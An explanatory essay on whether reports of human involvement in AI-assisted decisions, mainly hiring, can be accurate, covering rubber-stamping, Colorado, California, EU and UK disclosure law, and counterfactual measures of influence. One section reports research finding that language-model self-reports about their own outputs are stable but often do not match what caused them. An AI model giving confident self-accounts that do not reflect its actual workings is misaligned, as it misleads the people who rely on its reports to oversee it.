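# Can an AI system accurately report how much a human shaped its output?

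## What a report of human involvement claims, and who can make it

A report of human involvement is a statement about what a person did in producing a decision or a text. A person, an organisation or an AI system can make one. Such reports have become more common as software takes over scoring, ranking and drafting that staff used to do. Laws in Colorado and California that take effect on 1 January 2027 make some of them compulsory (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). Whether such a report can be true depends on what it claims, which is often unclear.

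Suppose a company receives 1,000 applications for a job. An AI system reads each application and scores it, which amounts to a recommendation to interview or reject. A recruiter then goes through the applications with the scores in view and confirms or changes each recommendation. One rejected candidate gets an email containing the sentence "an automated system was used and a human reviewed the decision".

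### Three claims in one sentence

The candidate could take the words "a human reviewed the decision" in any of these ways:

1. As a claim of presence: a person was part of the process. Somewhere between the score and the email, a recruiter had to confirm.
2. As a claim of activity: the person did some particular thing, such as opening the file, reading the covering letter, or spending four minutes on it.
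3. As a claim of influence: the result would have been different, or less likely, without the person.

Most candidates probably hope the company is claiming that a human influenced the decision, but it may have meant only that a human was present. That claim of presence can be true even if the human had no influence. Suppose the recruiter clicks "confirm" 1,000 times without opening a file. A human took part in every decision, but every candidate got the result the score alone would have given. This is usually called rubber-stamping, which means approving a machine's outputs without examining them in a way that could have changed the result. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses "fictional human oversight" for the wider arrangement, in which a reviewer is formally in place but lacks the time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentives to judge independently.

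Activity does not settle the matter either, because a recruiter might read every file carefully and agree with the system each time. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on human review of machine-built software, argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero "is not reviewing, whatever the process document says". Over 1,000 files that is a fair inference, at least if a competent recruiter could spot the errors, because a real check should have caught a few. For one candidate, the lack of an override proves very little, because an attentive recruiter who agrees with a sound score and an inattentive one who approves it without checking produce the same result.

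Influence can also come with hardly any activity. A recruiter who glances at a home address and rejects a candidate the system had recommended has changed the outcome without doing anything that amounts to a review. Each of the three claims therefore needs its own evidence, because they don't form a scale on which a stronger claim includes the weaker ones.

Regulators' sample sentences differ on this point. The August 2026 draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) offers model wording for notices to people who received an unfavourable decision. In one example, about a security deposit for a flat, the system's score and its inputs are "reviewed by an employee", which has the same ambiguity as the recruiter's email. In another, an employer tells a rejected candidate that the system's score and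 the interviewers' scores carried equal weight. That wording is much more useful, because anyone with the scores and the pass mark could work out whether the interviewers had made a difference.

### What "without the person" means

A claim of influence depends on a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if one thing had been absent. If a recruiter reviewed a candidate's file, nobody can observe what would have happened to that candidate without the review. Researchers can estimate the effect for groups by giving similar people the same task under different conditions.

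In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested how AI recommendations affect résumé screening. Their 528 participants, who were not hiring professionals, had four minutes per job to pick three of five candidates for an interview. In some rounds they saw no AI recommendation, in some a neutral one, and in others one that favoured candidates of a particular race. (The researchers simulated the AI.) With no recommendation or a neutral one, participants chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. The rounds without a recommendation provide an estimate of what participants would have chosen without the AI, so the experiment measures how much the AI influenced their choices. It doesn't measure how much the participants influenced the outcome, because every round included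 a human reviewer.

Seeing a score does not always have this effect. In a field experiment in selective college admissions, *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) found that reviewers' decisions did not systematically depend on which of two model scores they saw. Knowing only that the recruiter saw a score therefore doesn't establish whether it influenced the decision.

The phrase "without the person" can mislead in the case of the rubber-stamping recruiter. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define a "human in the loop" counterfactually, as someone without whose contribution the process cannot produce a decision. They call this role a gate, and a mandatory sign-off qualifies however routine it is. By that definition, the recruiter who clicks 1,000 times is necessary to all 1,000 decisions, because no rejection goes out until the recruiter clicks. This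 raises the question of whether the recruiter influences those decisions after all.

How much influence the recruiter appears to have depends on what takes the recruiter's place in the comparison. If the company removes the recruiter but keeps the sign-off step, the process stops, and the recruiter looks indispensable. If the software confirms each recommendation automatically instead, every candidate gets the same result as before. The second comparison is the relevant one for a candidate who wants to know whether a person's judgement could have helped or hurt. The first would credit a recruiter who approves everything with as much influence as one who judges each case. Baum and Laux warn that having to click "approve" for every decision does not make a person an overseer.

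### Who could make the report

Four sources could supply the information in the email: the AI system, the reviewer, the organisation that uses the system, and a stored record.

**The AI system** has access to little beyond its inputs. Suppose it runs on a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which writes by adding one small piece of text at a time. The text available to the model as it writes is its context window, which here contains the company's instructions, the job description and the application. The model has no other direct information about the current case, and it produces the score before the recruiter opens the file. If someone later asks what the recruiter did, the model can use whatever the company's software has since added to the context window. Otherwise, it has only general patterns from its training, which are enough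 to write something plausible about recruiters in general.

**The reviewer** knows what they did and what they were thinking, as far as they remember it, but cannot directly observe what they would have decided without the score. They may also not notice how much of the case the machine had prepared. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 recruiting professionals in the United States for about an hour each. The recruiters believed that they had final authority, but generative AI had shaped the material they based their decisions on by defining job qualifications, creating interview rubrics and summarising conversations with candidates. Participants described past work from memory, and three left out details, citing company policy. Surati and colleagues list these as limits of their study, and the same limits would apply to any reviewer's report.

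**The deployer**, meaning the organisation that uses the system to make or inform decisions about people, knows who must sign off, with what instructions and by what deadline, but not necessarily what happened to a given file. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, talked to more than 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* concludes that many employers were likely making decisions without meaningful human involvement. DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that most of the employers had thought their tools only supported decisions. The employers took part voluntarily and the ICO did not audit them, so the finding is no stronger than "likely". If the finding is right, many of these companies could have sent the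 candidate's email in good faith and still misled the candidate about the recruiter's part.

**A stored record** holds the events that someone designed the software to capture. A typical log entry is a line the software writes when something happens, such as a recruiter's account opening a file at 10:02 and closing it at 10:06. The entry can show that the file was open for four minutes, but not that the recruiter was reading it.

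### A self-report and a log entry

A log entry and a language model's statement can look alike, but they are produced in very different ways. Software writes the line "file opened at 10:02" because somebody opened the file. A bad clock or a shared password can make a log wrong, but if nobody opens the file, there is normally no line. A model's self-report is a statement about itself, including what caused its output, and the model produces it the same way it produces all its other text. A model asked for a self-report will usually give one, whether or not anything in its workings corresponds to it.

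A company that asks its AI system the same question twice and gets the same answer learns little about whether the answer is true. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models' descriptions of themselves were highly stable, at 0.8 to 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect consistency, but fitted other models about as well as the model that gave them. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) trained models to give better self-reports, but still warns that an unreliable self-report "can be worse than no self-report at all". It recommends treating the reports as advisory and checking them against independent tests before acting on them.

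Self-reports often have no bearing on the recruiter, who is not part of the model. They become relevant if, before the scoring begins, the recruiter types an instruction to prefer candidates with retail experience. Whether the recruiter shaped a particular score then depends on whether that instruction changed it, so a model that answers the question is making a claim about the causes of its own output. The model can quote the instruction correctly because it is in the context window, but how the instruction affected the score is much harder to report.

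### Two other questions

The first half of the candidate's email, "an automated system was used", is about whether AI was involved at all. Labels on AI-generated images and tools that try to detect machine-written essays address the same question. The answer doesn't show how much a human contributed, because the email's statement would be true whether the recruiter studied the file or never opened it.

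How much a human influenced a decision is also a separate question from whether the decision was good. A recruiter who overturns a sound score out of prejudice has a great deal of influence and makes the decision worse. If the recruiter had simply rubber-stamped the score, they would have had no influence, and the candidate might have been no worse off. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* found that reviewers were not systematically swayed, but notes that this does not establish that the models suited the decisions they informed, or even that the reviewers were doing the oversight expected of them.

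### What "accurate" means

An accurate report has to meet two conditions. The claim must be specific enough to be false, and it must match what happened.

"A human reviewed the decision" barely meets the first requirement, because it is hard to think of anything the recruiter could have done, short of being absent altogether, that would make it plainly untrue. By contrast, every part of "a recruiter opened your application after seeing its score, read your covering letter and left the recommendation unchanged" could be wrong. A log could show that the recruiter never opened the file, though probably only the recruiter could say whether they read the letter. This second statement describes what the recruiter did without claiming that it influenced the result, so it can be accurate even if the recruiter made no difference.

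A report can be accurate even if the human did little. In the rubber-stamped case, "A recruiter confirmed the system's recommendation without opening your file" would be accurate and more informative than the email.

A report can also meet both conditions by luck. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), researchers ran real trials, in which they intervened in models' internal computation, and sham trials, in which they did not. They asked the models whether anything had changed. On all 94 real trials and all 96 sham ones, one model answered that nothing had. Its answer was specific, and it was correct 96 times, but the researchers could not learn anything about a trial from the answer. The candidate's email has the same defect if the company sends identical wording to everyone it rejects, whatever the recruiter did with the file. Checking one report against the facts is therefore a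 weak test of its source. A better test is to compare cases in which the human did different things and see whether the report changes with them.

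## What disclosure laws ask to be reported

From 1 January 2027, a company in Colorado that rejects someone with the help of software will often have to tell that person what the software did. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which became law on 14 May 2026, imposes this duty for decisions about jobs, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. The Act calls the software automated decision-making technology (ADMT), which it defines as technology that uses personal data to compute an output, such as a score or a recommendation, for making, guiding or assisting a decision about an individual. The system that scores the 1,000 applications easily fits that definition.

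Before using the system, the company must give the candidate notice that it will do so, and a prominent public posting is enough. If the system "materially influenced" a decision against the candidate, the company has 30 days to send a plain-language description of the decision and the technology's role in it. That letter must also explain how to get more information, correct wrong data and ask for a human review.

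The Act does not require the company to describe the recruiter's role. The company could write, "Our system scored your application 41 out of 100, and we rejected every application below 50." This would describe the technology's role, but the candidate would not learn whether anyone had opened the file.

### The August draft and its sample sentences

The Act leaves the details of the letter to the state's Attorney General. The Colorado Department of Law's draft rules of August 2026 go further than the Act and would require companies to describe the technology's role "along with the role of any human reviewer(s)". The department also supplied sample sentences for different sectors, and the information they give the recipient varies a great deal.

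Several disclosures mention only that a human was involved. A student who receives half a scholarship reads that "a human reviewer verified the outcome of the decision", and an employee passed over for promotion reads that two human reviewers reviewed the decision. Like the rejected candidate's email, neither sentence explains what the reviewers did. "Verified" suggests some kind of check, but the student cannot tell whether the reviewer reread the bank statements or only made sure that the letter matched the system's output.

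In another example, an organisation refuses a grant for home-buying costs because the applicant's income exceeds the programme's $75,000 limit. The sample letter states that an employee reviewed the decision. It also calls the income limit an automatic denial factor, so the employee could have caught a wrong income figure but could not have waived the limit. Together, these two statements tell the applicant more about the employee's possible influence than the statement about the review does alone.

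The draft's clearest samples cover decisions made without a human. In them, a landlord setting a deposit, a bank sending a debt to collections and an insurer refusing a claim each write that an automated system was the "sole basis" of the decision. Even one employee would make this statement false if they changed the result. Companies also have little reason to exaggerate the system's role.

The example with the "equally weighted" scores comes closest to reporting a person's influence. Suppose the employer averages the system's score and the interviewers' score, and the pass mark is 60. A candidate with 40 from the system and 70 from the interviewers averages 55 and fails. The candidate would have passed on the interviewers' score alone, so the system's score changed the outcome. An interview score of 80 would also have changed it, by raising the average to 60. The draft required a company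 to disclose a score that was a principal reason for the outcome, but it did not expressly require the company to disclose the pass mark, which the candidate needs for this calculation.

The draft also required a company to describe accurately the decision, the technology's role and the main reasons. A company that could not explain how the technology had influenced the decision failed to comply. This accuracy rule did not mention the human reviewer, but a more general rule prohibited anything false or misleading in communications with consumers, which covered every sentence in the letter. If the two reviewers of the promotion had approved the system's output without reading it, the phrase "reviewed by two human reviewers" would arguably have broken the general rule.

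Some candidates would have received no description of anyone's role in the decision. In one of the draft's examples, an employer's system uses information from a consumer report to pick 10 of 87 applicants for interview. The employer sends the other 77 the notice that federal credit-reporting law already requires. The draft let that notice replace the Colorado letter if the employer added the instructions for getting more information and the explanation of rights, but it did not require a description of the technology's role.

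### When a score counts as an influence

The company owes the candidate a letter only if the score "materially influenced" the decision. Under the Act's definition, the output must be a "non-de minimis" factor, meaning one that is not too small to matter, and it must affect the outcome. The second requirement is unclear because the Act lists ranking, scoring and recommending as ways of affecting an outcome. Affecting the outcome could mean that the result would have been different without the score, or only that the score entered into the decision.

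The Act's definition excludes software that an individual uses solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft or present information for human review. Some of these tools may matter a great deal. Recruiters in Surati and colleagues' study described generative AI summarising their conversations with candidates, and a misleading summary may lead a recruiter to reject someone. If the tool only summarises, a Colorado employer would not have to report its role.

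In August the Department of Law asked the public to choose between two ways of applying the definition. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) calls them Standard 1 and Standard 2, but their content suggests more memorable names:

- **The trivial-factor standard** (Standard 1) would have exempted a score only if its impact was trifling, trivial or incidental. A score would still count if other things mattered more.
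- **The substantial-factor standard** (Standard 2) would have exempted a score that was not a substantial factor. A score could fall outside the Act if independent information played a significantly larger part.

Under both versions, the law would presume material influence if an output such as a score concerned the individual, if the decision-maker saw it or it screened what the decision-maker saw, and if it was consistent with the outcome. In *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, the employment law firm Fisher Phillips points out that a recruiter who looks at a ranked list and hires from the top would trigger this presumption.

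The two standards differed in how a company could rebut the presumption. Suppose a recruiter sees a score of 35, reads the whole application, finds the experience thin and rejects it. Under the trivial-factor standard, good evidence would have been a judgement the recruiter recorded before the score became available, proof that the recruiter never viewed the score, or a decision that went against it. A documented and consistently applied cut-off, such as a minimum grade average, would also have counted. None of these exists in this example, so the company would have needed other persuasive evidence of independent judgement.

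The same recruiter would be in a much better position under the substantial-factor standard. The company would point out that the recruiter independently reviewed substantial information, reached an outcome consistent with it, had the authority to decide based on that review, and understood the subject well enough to carry it out. Byte Back (2026), a law-firm blog, concluded that this version would make it easier for a company to argue that its technology was outside the Act.

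The best evidence under the trivial-factor standard bears directly on influence, because a score the recruiter had not yet seen cannot have changed the recruiter's mind. The substantial-factor standard instead accepts evidence of activity, such as reading the file, which is easier to collect but weaker. A recruiter can read an entire file and still be swayed by the score, much as biased recommendations swayed the participants in Wilson and colleagues' study.

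### Agreement as evidence

An interim draft of 6 October adopted the substantial-factor standard and kept the presumption. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) set out the objections of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation. The main objection was that the presumption "conflates correlation with causation", because it would apply equally to a trained reviewer who reached the system's conclusion independently and one who copied it. Crenshaw added that the presumption penalised accuracy, since a good reviewer and a good system will often agree, and that it weakened the incentive to have people review decisions.

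If the recruiter and the system both reject a candidate who lacks a required qualification, their agreement is little evidence of whether one influenced the other. For the same reason, it can't show that the recruiter was independent. Somebody has to bear the burden of an uncertain case. The candidate can't find out what the recruiter read or when the score appeared on the screen, but the company can, and it can arrange its process so that the evidence exists. That seems the best argument for a presumption against the company, though it supports one the company has a realistic chance of rebutting.

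Crenshaw's proposed replacement also has a weakness. The Chamber wanted the rule to depend on whether the decision-maker has authority and understanding, independently reviews relevant information, and can still approve, change or reject the result. The recruiter who clicks "confirm" 1,000 times has the authority, probably has the understanding, and could have rejected any of the recommendations, so only the independent review requirement distinguishes that recruiter from a careful one.

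Other commenters disagreed about how widely the law should apply. CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, asked for a higher threshold, noting that Colorado's was significantly lower than California's. EPIC, a privacy group, joined the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay in calling for stronger rules. A low threshold clearly helps the people the decisions affect, because a candidate whose case falls outside the Act gets no letter and so has nothing to dispute.

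### The rules Colorado adopted

The Attorney General adopted the rules on 19 November 2026. According to the wording quoted in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, the law presumes material influence when the technology produces an output such as a score about a person and the employer reviews it "before or during the decision-making process". In August and October, the presumption also required the score to agree with the outcome, but the wording Staney quotes does not include this condition. Disagreement is instead among the evidence that can rebut the presumption.

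If so, the Chamber's complaint about correlation no longer applies to the rule, but the presumption is now broader. It applies as soon as the recruiter sees the score, even if the recruiter then rejects a candidate the system recommended, though in that case the company has an obvious rebuttal.

The evidence that can rebut the presumption draws on both August standards. A company can show that the person deciding:

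- carried out an independent review or analysis of substantial information other than the output;
- had the time reasonably necessary to do it;
- had the authority to conduct their own review;
- had the relevant expertise.

It can also show that the decision went against the output. Neither August list included the item about time, which the 1,000 clicks would fail most plainly. Staney observes that employers bought these tools to get through applications faster, and that the speed now counts as evidence against them.

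In the rules' hiring example, a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at each one's AI score. The law still presumes that the score had a material influence, because the manager saw it while deciding. The manager can probably rebut this presumption, but only with evidence of the review. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot rebut it. Fisher Phillips, which Staney quotes on the final rules, warns that saying a human made the final call does not rebut the presumption by itself.

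Much of the August draft's procedure survived. The company still has 10 days to confirm a request for human review and 45 days to complete it, and it still may not use AI to assist in that review. It now has 15 days to answer a request for more information. The draft had required an immediate answer online and one within 10 business days by post or email. Staney describes the 30-day letter as explaining the tool's role and does not mention a human reviewer's. The August sample sentences are therefore best read as a guide to what the regulator had in mind rather than as wording the law now requires.

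None of this is currently enforceable. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that enforcement has been suspended since the AI company xAI sued in April 2026 over the law the Act replaced. According to Staney, the court's order lasts until two weeks after the judge rules, and the adopted rules were not yet final in early December. The Act is still due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Once enforcement begins, only the Attorney General can bring a case, and companies will usually get 60 days to fix a violation first.

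A successful rebuttal takes the technology outside the Act for that decision, so the company no longer has to send the candidate the letter. The candidates whose files a recruiter read most carefully may therefore hear the least about how the company decided.

### Reports of a second review

A candidate who gets the letter can ask for a "meaningful human review", which the company must offer as far as is commercially reasonable. The Colorado General Assembly required the reviewer to have authority to approve, change or override the decision, be trained, consider the relevant primary evidence that is available, and not "default to the system output". The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the output's purpose, its limitations and the main factors behind it. Crenshaw wrote that the Act required only a trained person with the authority to override, but this omits the primary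 evidence requirement and the ban on defaulting to the output, which are the parts that would exclude a reviewer who approves the output without examining it.

The August draft required the company to report on this review far more specifically than on the original decision. The company had to give the reviewer's decision, the type of review, the factors considered and the reasons. Those reasons had to concern the evidence in the case, not the system's general logic. The rejected candidate might be told that a second recruiter had looked at two references, found that they confirmed four years of retail experience, and still considered the management experience too short. Each statement in such a report is a claim about what the reviewer did, and could be false.

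The Colorado Department of Law also defined a meaningful review in the draft as one that "could change" the outcome. This is weaker than a claim that the review did influence the outcome. The department reasonably treated a full reversal as a sign that a review had been meaningful, but left open what a confirmation showed. In one example, a shop refuses a customer a credit card. The reviewer checks that the software worked properly, sees that the customer's credit score is below the threshold, and confirms the refusal without examining the underlying evidence. The department counted this as a meaningful review, although the reviewer had checked the software without making a fresh judgement about whether to grant the card.

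### California's test for human involvement

California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making technology take effect on the same day as Colorado's Act but apply to fewer companies and tools. Zweifel-Keegan explains that they cover a business only if it meets one of three thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million or handling the personal information of 100,000 consumers or households. The technology must also replace or substantially replace human decision-making, which means that the business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement.

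The regulations define human involvement by three conditions. First, the reviewer must know how to interpret the output and use it. Second, they must analyse it alongside whatever else is relevant to the decision. Third, they need the power to act on what they find, by making the decision themselves or changing it. The reviewer does not need to have changed a result, so a recruiter who reads every file and agrees with the system every time meets all three conditions. The recruiter who confirms 1,000 scores without reviewing them fails the second, whatever their job title.

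Where the regulations apply, the notice a business gives candidates before using the system must cover the type of output, how the business uses it, whether it is the only factor or one of several, and what the human's role is. Afterwards, a candidate who asks for access can learn the system's purpose, how it processed their information, the specific output, the outcome, and how the business used the output to reach that outcome. The last item is close to what the rejected candidate wants to know. The business could answer the candidate with "We rejected everyone scoring below 50", but hardly with "We took your score into account".

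A business must give the notice describing the human's role only if its technology counts as ADMT, and the technology counts only if nobody meets the three conditions for human involvement. The notice will therefore describe people whose part in the decision fell short of those conditions, such as a recruiter who forwards the results. A business whose recruiters meet the conditions doesn't have to describe what they do.

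A California employer can treat a careful recruiter's work as taking the system outside the regulations. But Colorado law presumes that the score mattered once the recruiter has seen it, and the employer needs evidence of much the same work to show otherwise.

### The European Union

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, with exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that other laws authorise. Organisations that make such decisions must also disclose that automated decision-making exists and give meaningful information about its logic. These specific duties don't apply when a person takes the decision, so companies have a strong reason to say that a person did.

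In guidelines on automated decisions revised in February 2018, Europe's data protection authorities warn that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by fabricating human involvement. For example, if someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without any actual influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. Oversight must be more than a "token gesture", and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The example concerns the reviewer's influence, but these conditions concern authority, competence and activity, which an organisation can document more easily.

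SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the probability that people would repay their debts, and a lender refused someone a loan after receiving the figure. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even if a person at the lender signs the refusal. This test depends on the machine's influence on the lender, which the pattern over many applications can help to show. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost every instance.

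The ruling matters for recruitment because many employers buy their candidate scoring from a supplier. If an employer draws strongly on those scores, the supplier may itself be making an automated decision under the GDPR, even though it never speaks to the candidate and cannot see what the recruiter does.

Uber drivers in the Netherlands tested the "token gesture" idea in court after Uber deactivated their accounts over suspected fraud. Uber maintained that its staff had reviewed the cases, and a district court accepted this in 2021. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023, ruling that Uber had failed to show that the human intervention was much more than a symbolic act. Uber lost because it could not establish that what its employees did amounted to a review, even though their presence was not in dispute. This puts it in the position of a Colorado employer with no evidence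 to rebut the presumption.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including recruitment systems, and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The decision need not be solely automated, so a company still has this duty when a recruiter is involved. Like Colorado's statute, though, the article requires an account only of the AI system's role, so the human's role has to be inferred. As adopted in 2024, the Act made Article 86 applicable from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main obligations for high-risk systems.

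### The United Kingdom

The UK inherited Article 22 and replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Article 22B restricts solely automated decisions that rely on sensitive data, such as health data. Article 22C requires organisations to tell people about significant automated decisions and to let them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Article 22D allows ministers to specify by regulation which cases do or do not count as meaningful human involvement.

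An employer therefore has to judge its own recruiters' work before it knows whether Article 22C requires it to give candidates any information. An employer that wrongly believes its tools only support decisions, as many employers in the ICO's review probably did, would not give candidates that information.

### Two rules about texts

Some disclosure rules concern what a person contributed to a text. When an organisation publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest, Article 50(4) of the AI Act requires it to disclose that the text is artificial. This duty does not apply if the text has been through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. Under the 2024 timetable, this article also applied from 2 August 2026.

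The exemption is much like those for human decision-makers, but its standard is lower. The article sets no requirements for the editor's time, expertise or independence. A news site could publish an AI-written report on a council meeting after an editor had read it once and changed nothing, and the report would carry no label, just like one written entirely by a reporter.

The US Copyright Office instead asks applicants to describe the human contribution, because US copyright protects only human authorship. Under guidance from March 2023, people who register a work containing AI-generated material must disclose that material, briefly explain what the human author contributed, and exclude from their claim any AI-generated parts that are more than minimal. For example, an applicant might write that she wrote the text of a graphic novel and arranged its AI-generated images. Stating only that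 a human was involved would not be enough, because the Office has to know which parts the applicant claims.

### Presence, activity or influence

The table sorts these rules by what an organisation must state or show in a notice, an application or its own defence.

| Rule | What the organisation must state or show | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, letter after an adverse outcome | The technology's role in the decision | Influence, but the machine's |
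| Colorado, August draft on human reviewers | The role of any reviewer | Mostly presence in the sample sentences; the "equally weighted" scores support a claim of influence |
| Colorado, rebutting the presumption | Independent review, time, authority and expertise, or a decision against the output | Mostly activity, as evidence about the machine's influence |
| California, human involvement | Understanding and analysis of the output and other information, with authority to decide | Activity |
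| GDPR Article 22, with the guidelines and the Uber ruling | Human involvement that is more than symbolic | Activity, with influence as the underlying concern |
| SCHUFA judgment | How strongly the user of a score draws on it | Influence, but the machine's |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Influence, but the machine's |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Whether human involvement was meaningful | Activity |
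| AI Act, Article 50(4) | Human review or editorial control, and editorial responsibility | Presence, with minimal activity |
| US Copyright Office | What the human author contributed | Activity |

None of these rules requires an organisation to state that the result would have been different without the person. When a rule does depend on influence, it is usually the machine's influence, which cannot be determined from evidence about the person's. In the example with the equally weighted scores, the system and the interviewers could each have changed the result, so proof that the interviewers had influence would not show that the system had none.

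All of these duties fall on people and organisations: the deployer in Colorado, the business in California, the data controller in Europe, the publisher, and the applicant for copyright. A company could have its AI system draft the rejected candidate's letter, including the sentence about the recruiter, but the company would still be responsible for whether that sentence was true.

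## When a person has influenced a decision

Whether a person influenced a decision depends on what would have happened without their judgement. The same test works for a machine. A scoring system influenced a rejection if the recruiter would have been more likely to invite the candidate without it. There are several reasonable ways to compare a decision with what would have happened otherwise, and they give very different answers even for one recruiter working through one pile of applications.

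### The recruiter's 1,000 files

The numbers in this example are fictional. The system reads 1,000 applications and recommends rejecting 400 candidates and interviewing 600. The recruiter overturns 20 of the rejections and confirms the other recommendations, so 380 candidates get a rejection and 620 get an interview.

Suppose somebody also knows, as no real employer does, what the recruiter would have decided about each candidate without the system. On 880 files the recruiter would have reached the same result as the system, and on the other 120, which include the 20 overturned rejections, the opposite one. The files then fall into three groups:

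- On 20 files, the two disagreed and the recruiter's view prevailed. The person changed the machine's result in 2% of all files.
- On 100 files (120 minus 20), the recruiter would have decided differently alone but went along with the system. The machine changed the person's result in 10% of files.
- On 880 files, or 88%, both would have reached the same result.

By this count the machine had five times as much influence as the person, even though the person had the final say on every file.

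A log of overrides would show the 20 files but not the 100. A second recruiter might also overturn 20 rejections but would have agreed with the system about everyone else anyway. The two recruiters would have the same override rate, even though the system changed 100 of the first recruiter's results and none of the second's. An override rate therefore can't establish how much the system influenced the person.

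Even the 20 overturned rejections can be reported as different percentages, depending on which files are counted. They are 2% of all files, 5% of the rejections the system recommended, and 17% of the files on which the recruiter and the system would have differed. None of them are among the 380 people who received a rejection, because every override turned a rejection into an interview. The company could truthfully tell rejected candidates that its recruiter overturns 5% of the system's rejections, but the recruiter did not change the system's recommendation for any of them.

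### When either would have been enough

The definition of influence is hard to apply to the 880 files on which the system and the recruiter agree. When both would have rejected a candidate, removing either one would not change the outcome, because the system's recommendation would have stood without the recruiter and the recruiter would have rejected the candidate without the system. By a simple counterfactual test, then, neither influenced the rejection, even though they plainly produced it between them.

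Lawyers and philosophers call this overdetermination, meaning that more than one cause was enough to produce the result. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, discuss the standard legal example, in which two people carelessly light separate fires that merge and burn down a house, though either fire alone would have destroyed it. Courts often ask whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's act, a test that would clear both defendants here. According to Ferey and Dehez, the test goes wrong because it only compares the whole group with the group minus one member, so it misses people who contributed but whose absence would not have changed the result.

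Their remedy is the Shapley value, a rule for dividing a joint result that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. Imagine that the parties arrive one at a time. Each gets credit for whatever changes when it arrives, and its share is the average of that credit over every possible order of arrival. For the agreed rejection there are two orders:

1. The system arrives first and is enough to reject the candidate. The recruiter then adds nothing.
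2. The recruiter arrives first and is enough to reject the candidate. The system then adds nothing.

Each party gets all the credit in one order and none in the other, so each gets half.

The shares need not be equal. In another of Ferey and Dehez's examples, three firms pour chemicals into a salmon pond, and it takes 75 units to kill the fish. One firm pours 50 units and the other two pour 30 each, so the fish die only if the largest polluter and at least one other firm pollute. Under the but-for test, only the largest polluter would be responsible, whereas the Shapley value assigns it two thirds of the damage and each smaller firm one sixth.

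Of the 1,000 files, the recruiter gets full credit for the 20 overrides, half credit for each of the 880 files on which the recruiter and the system agreed, and none for the 100 on which the system prevailed. That adds up to 460 files, which gives the recruiter a 46% share in producing the results, although the recruiter changed only 2% of them. The system gets the remaining 54%.

This calculation is a seriously flawed basis for telling candidates what a recruiter did, because it uses only what each party would have decided alone. A recruiter who never opened a file still gets half the credit for the decision if they would have agreed with the system after reading it. The calculation also needs an assumption about what happens when a party is absent. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which also uses the Shapley value,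 notes that the behaviour of parties outside the group under consideration is undefined. The half-and-half split assumes that nobody gets rejected if neither the recruiter nor the system acts. But a candidate whom nobody considers doesn't get an interview either, and if that counts as a rejection, the recruiter and the system changed nothing and there is no credit to divide between them.

Some philosophers doubt that a joint result can always be divided. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) uses the Shapley value to apportion a group's blame, but cites Cooper's 1968 argument that collective moral responsibility does not always divide among the members.

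### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, treat overdetermination differently. They count how many other things would have had to change before the result depended on one person. If that number is N, the person's degree of responsibility is 1/(N+1), and someone who was not a cause gets zero.

Their main example is an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six voters on the winning side could have changed the result alone, so N is 0 and each has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have had to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. If both the recruiter and the system would have rejected a job applicant, N is 1, because the rejection would have depended on the recruiter only if the system had recommended an interview. The recruiter therefore has a degree of 1/2.

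The Shapley value was also one half here, but degrees of responsibility, unlike shares, need not add up to 1. The degrees of the six winning voters in the close election add up to 6. If a company used this degree to tell a candidate that "the recruiter was 50% responsible", the candidate could easily assume that something else was responsible for the other 50%.

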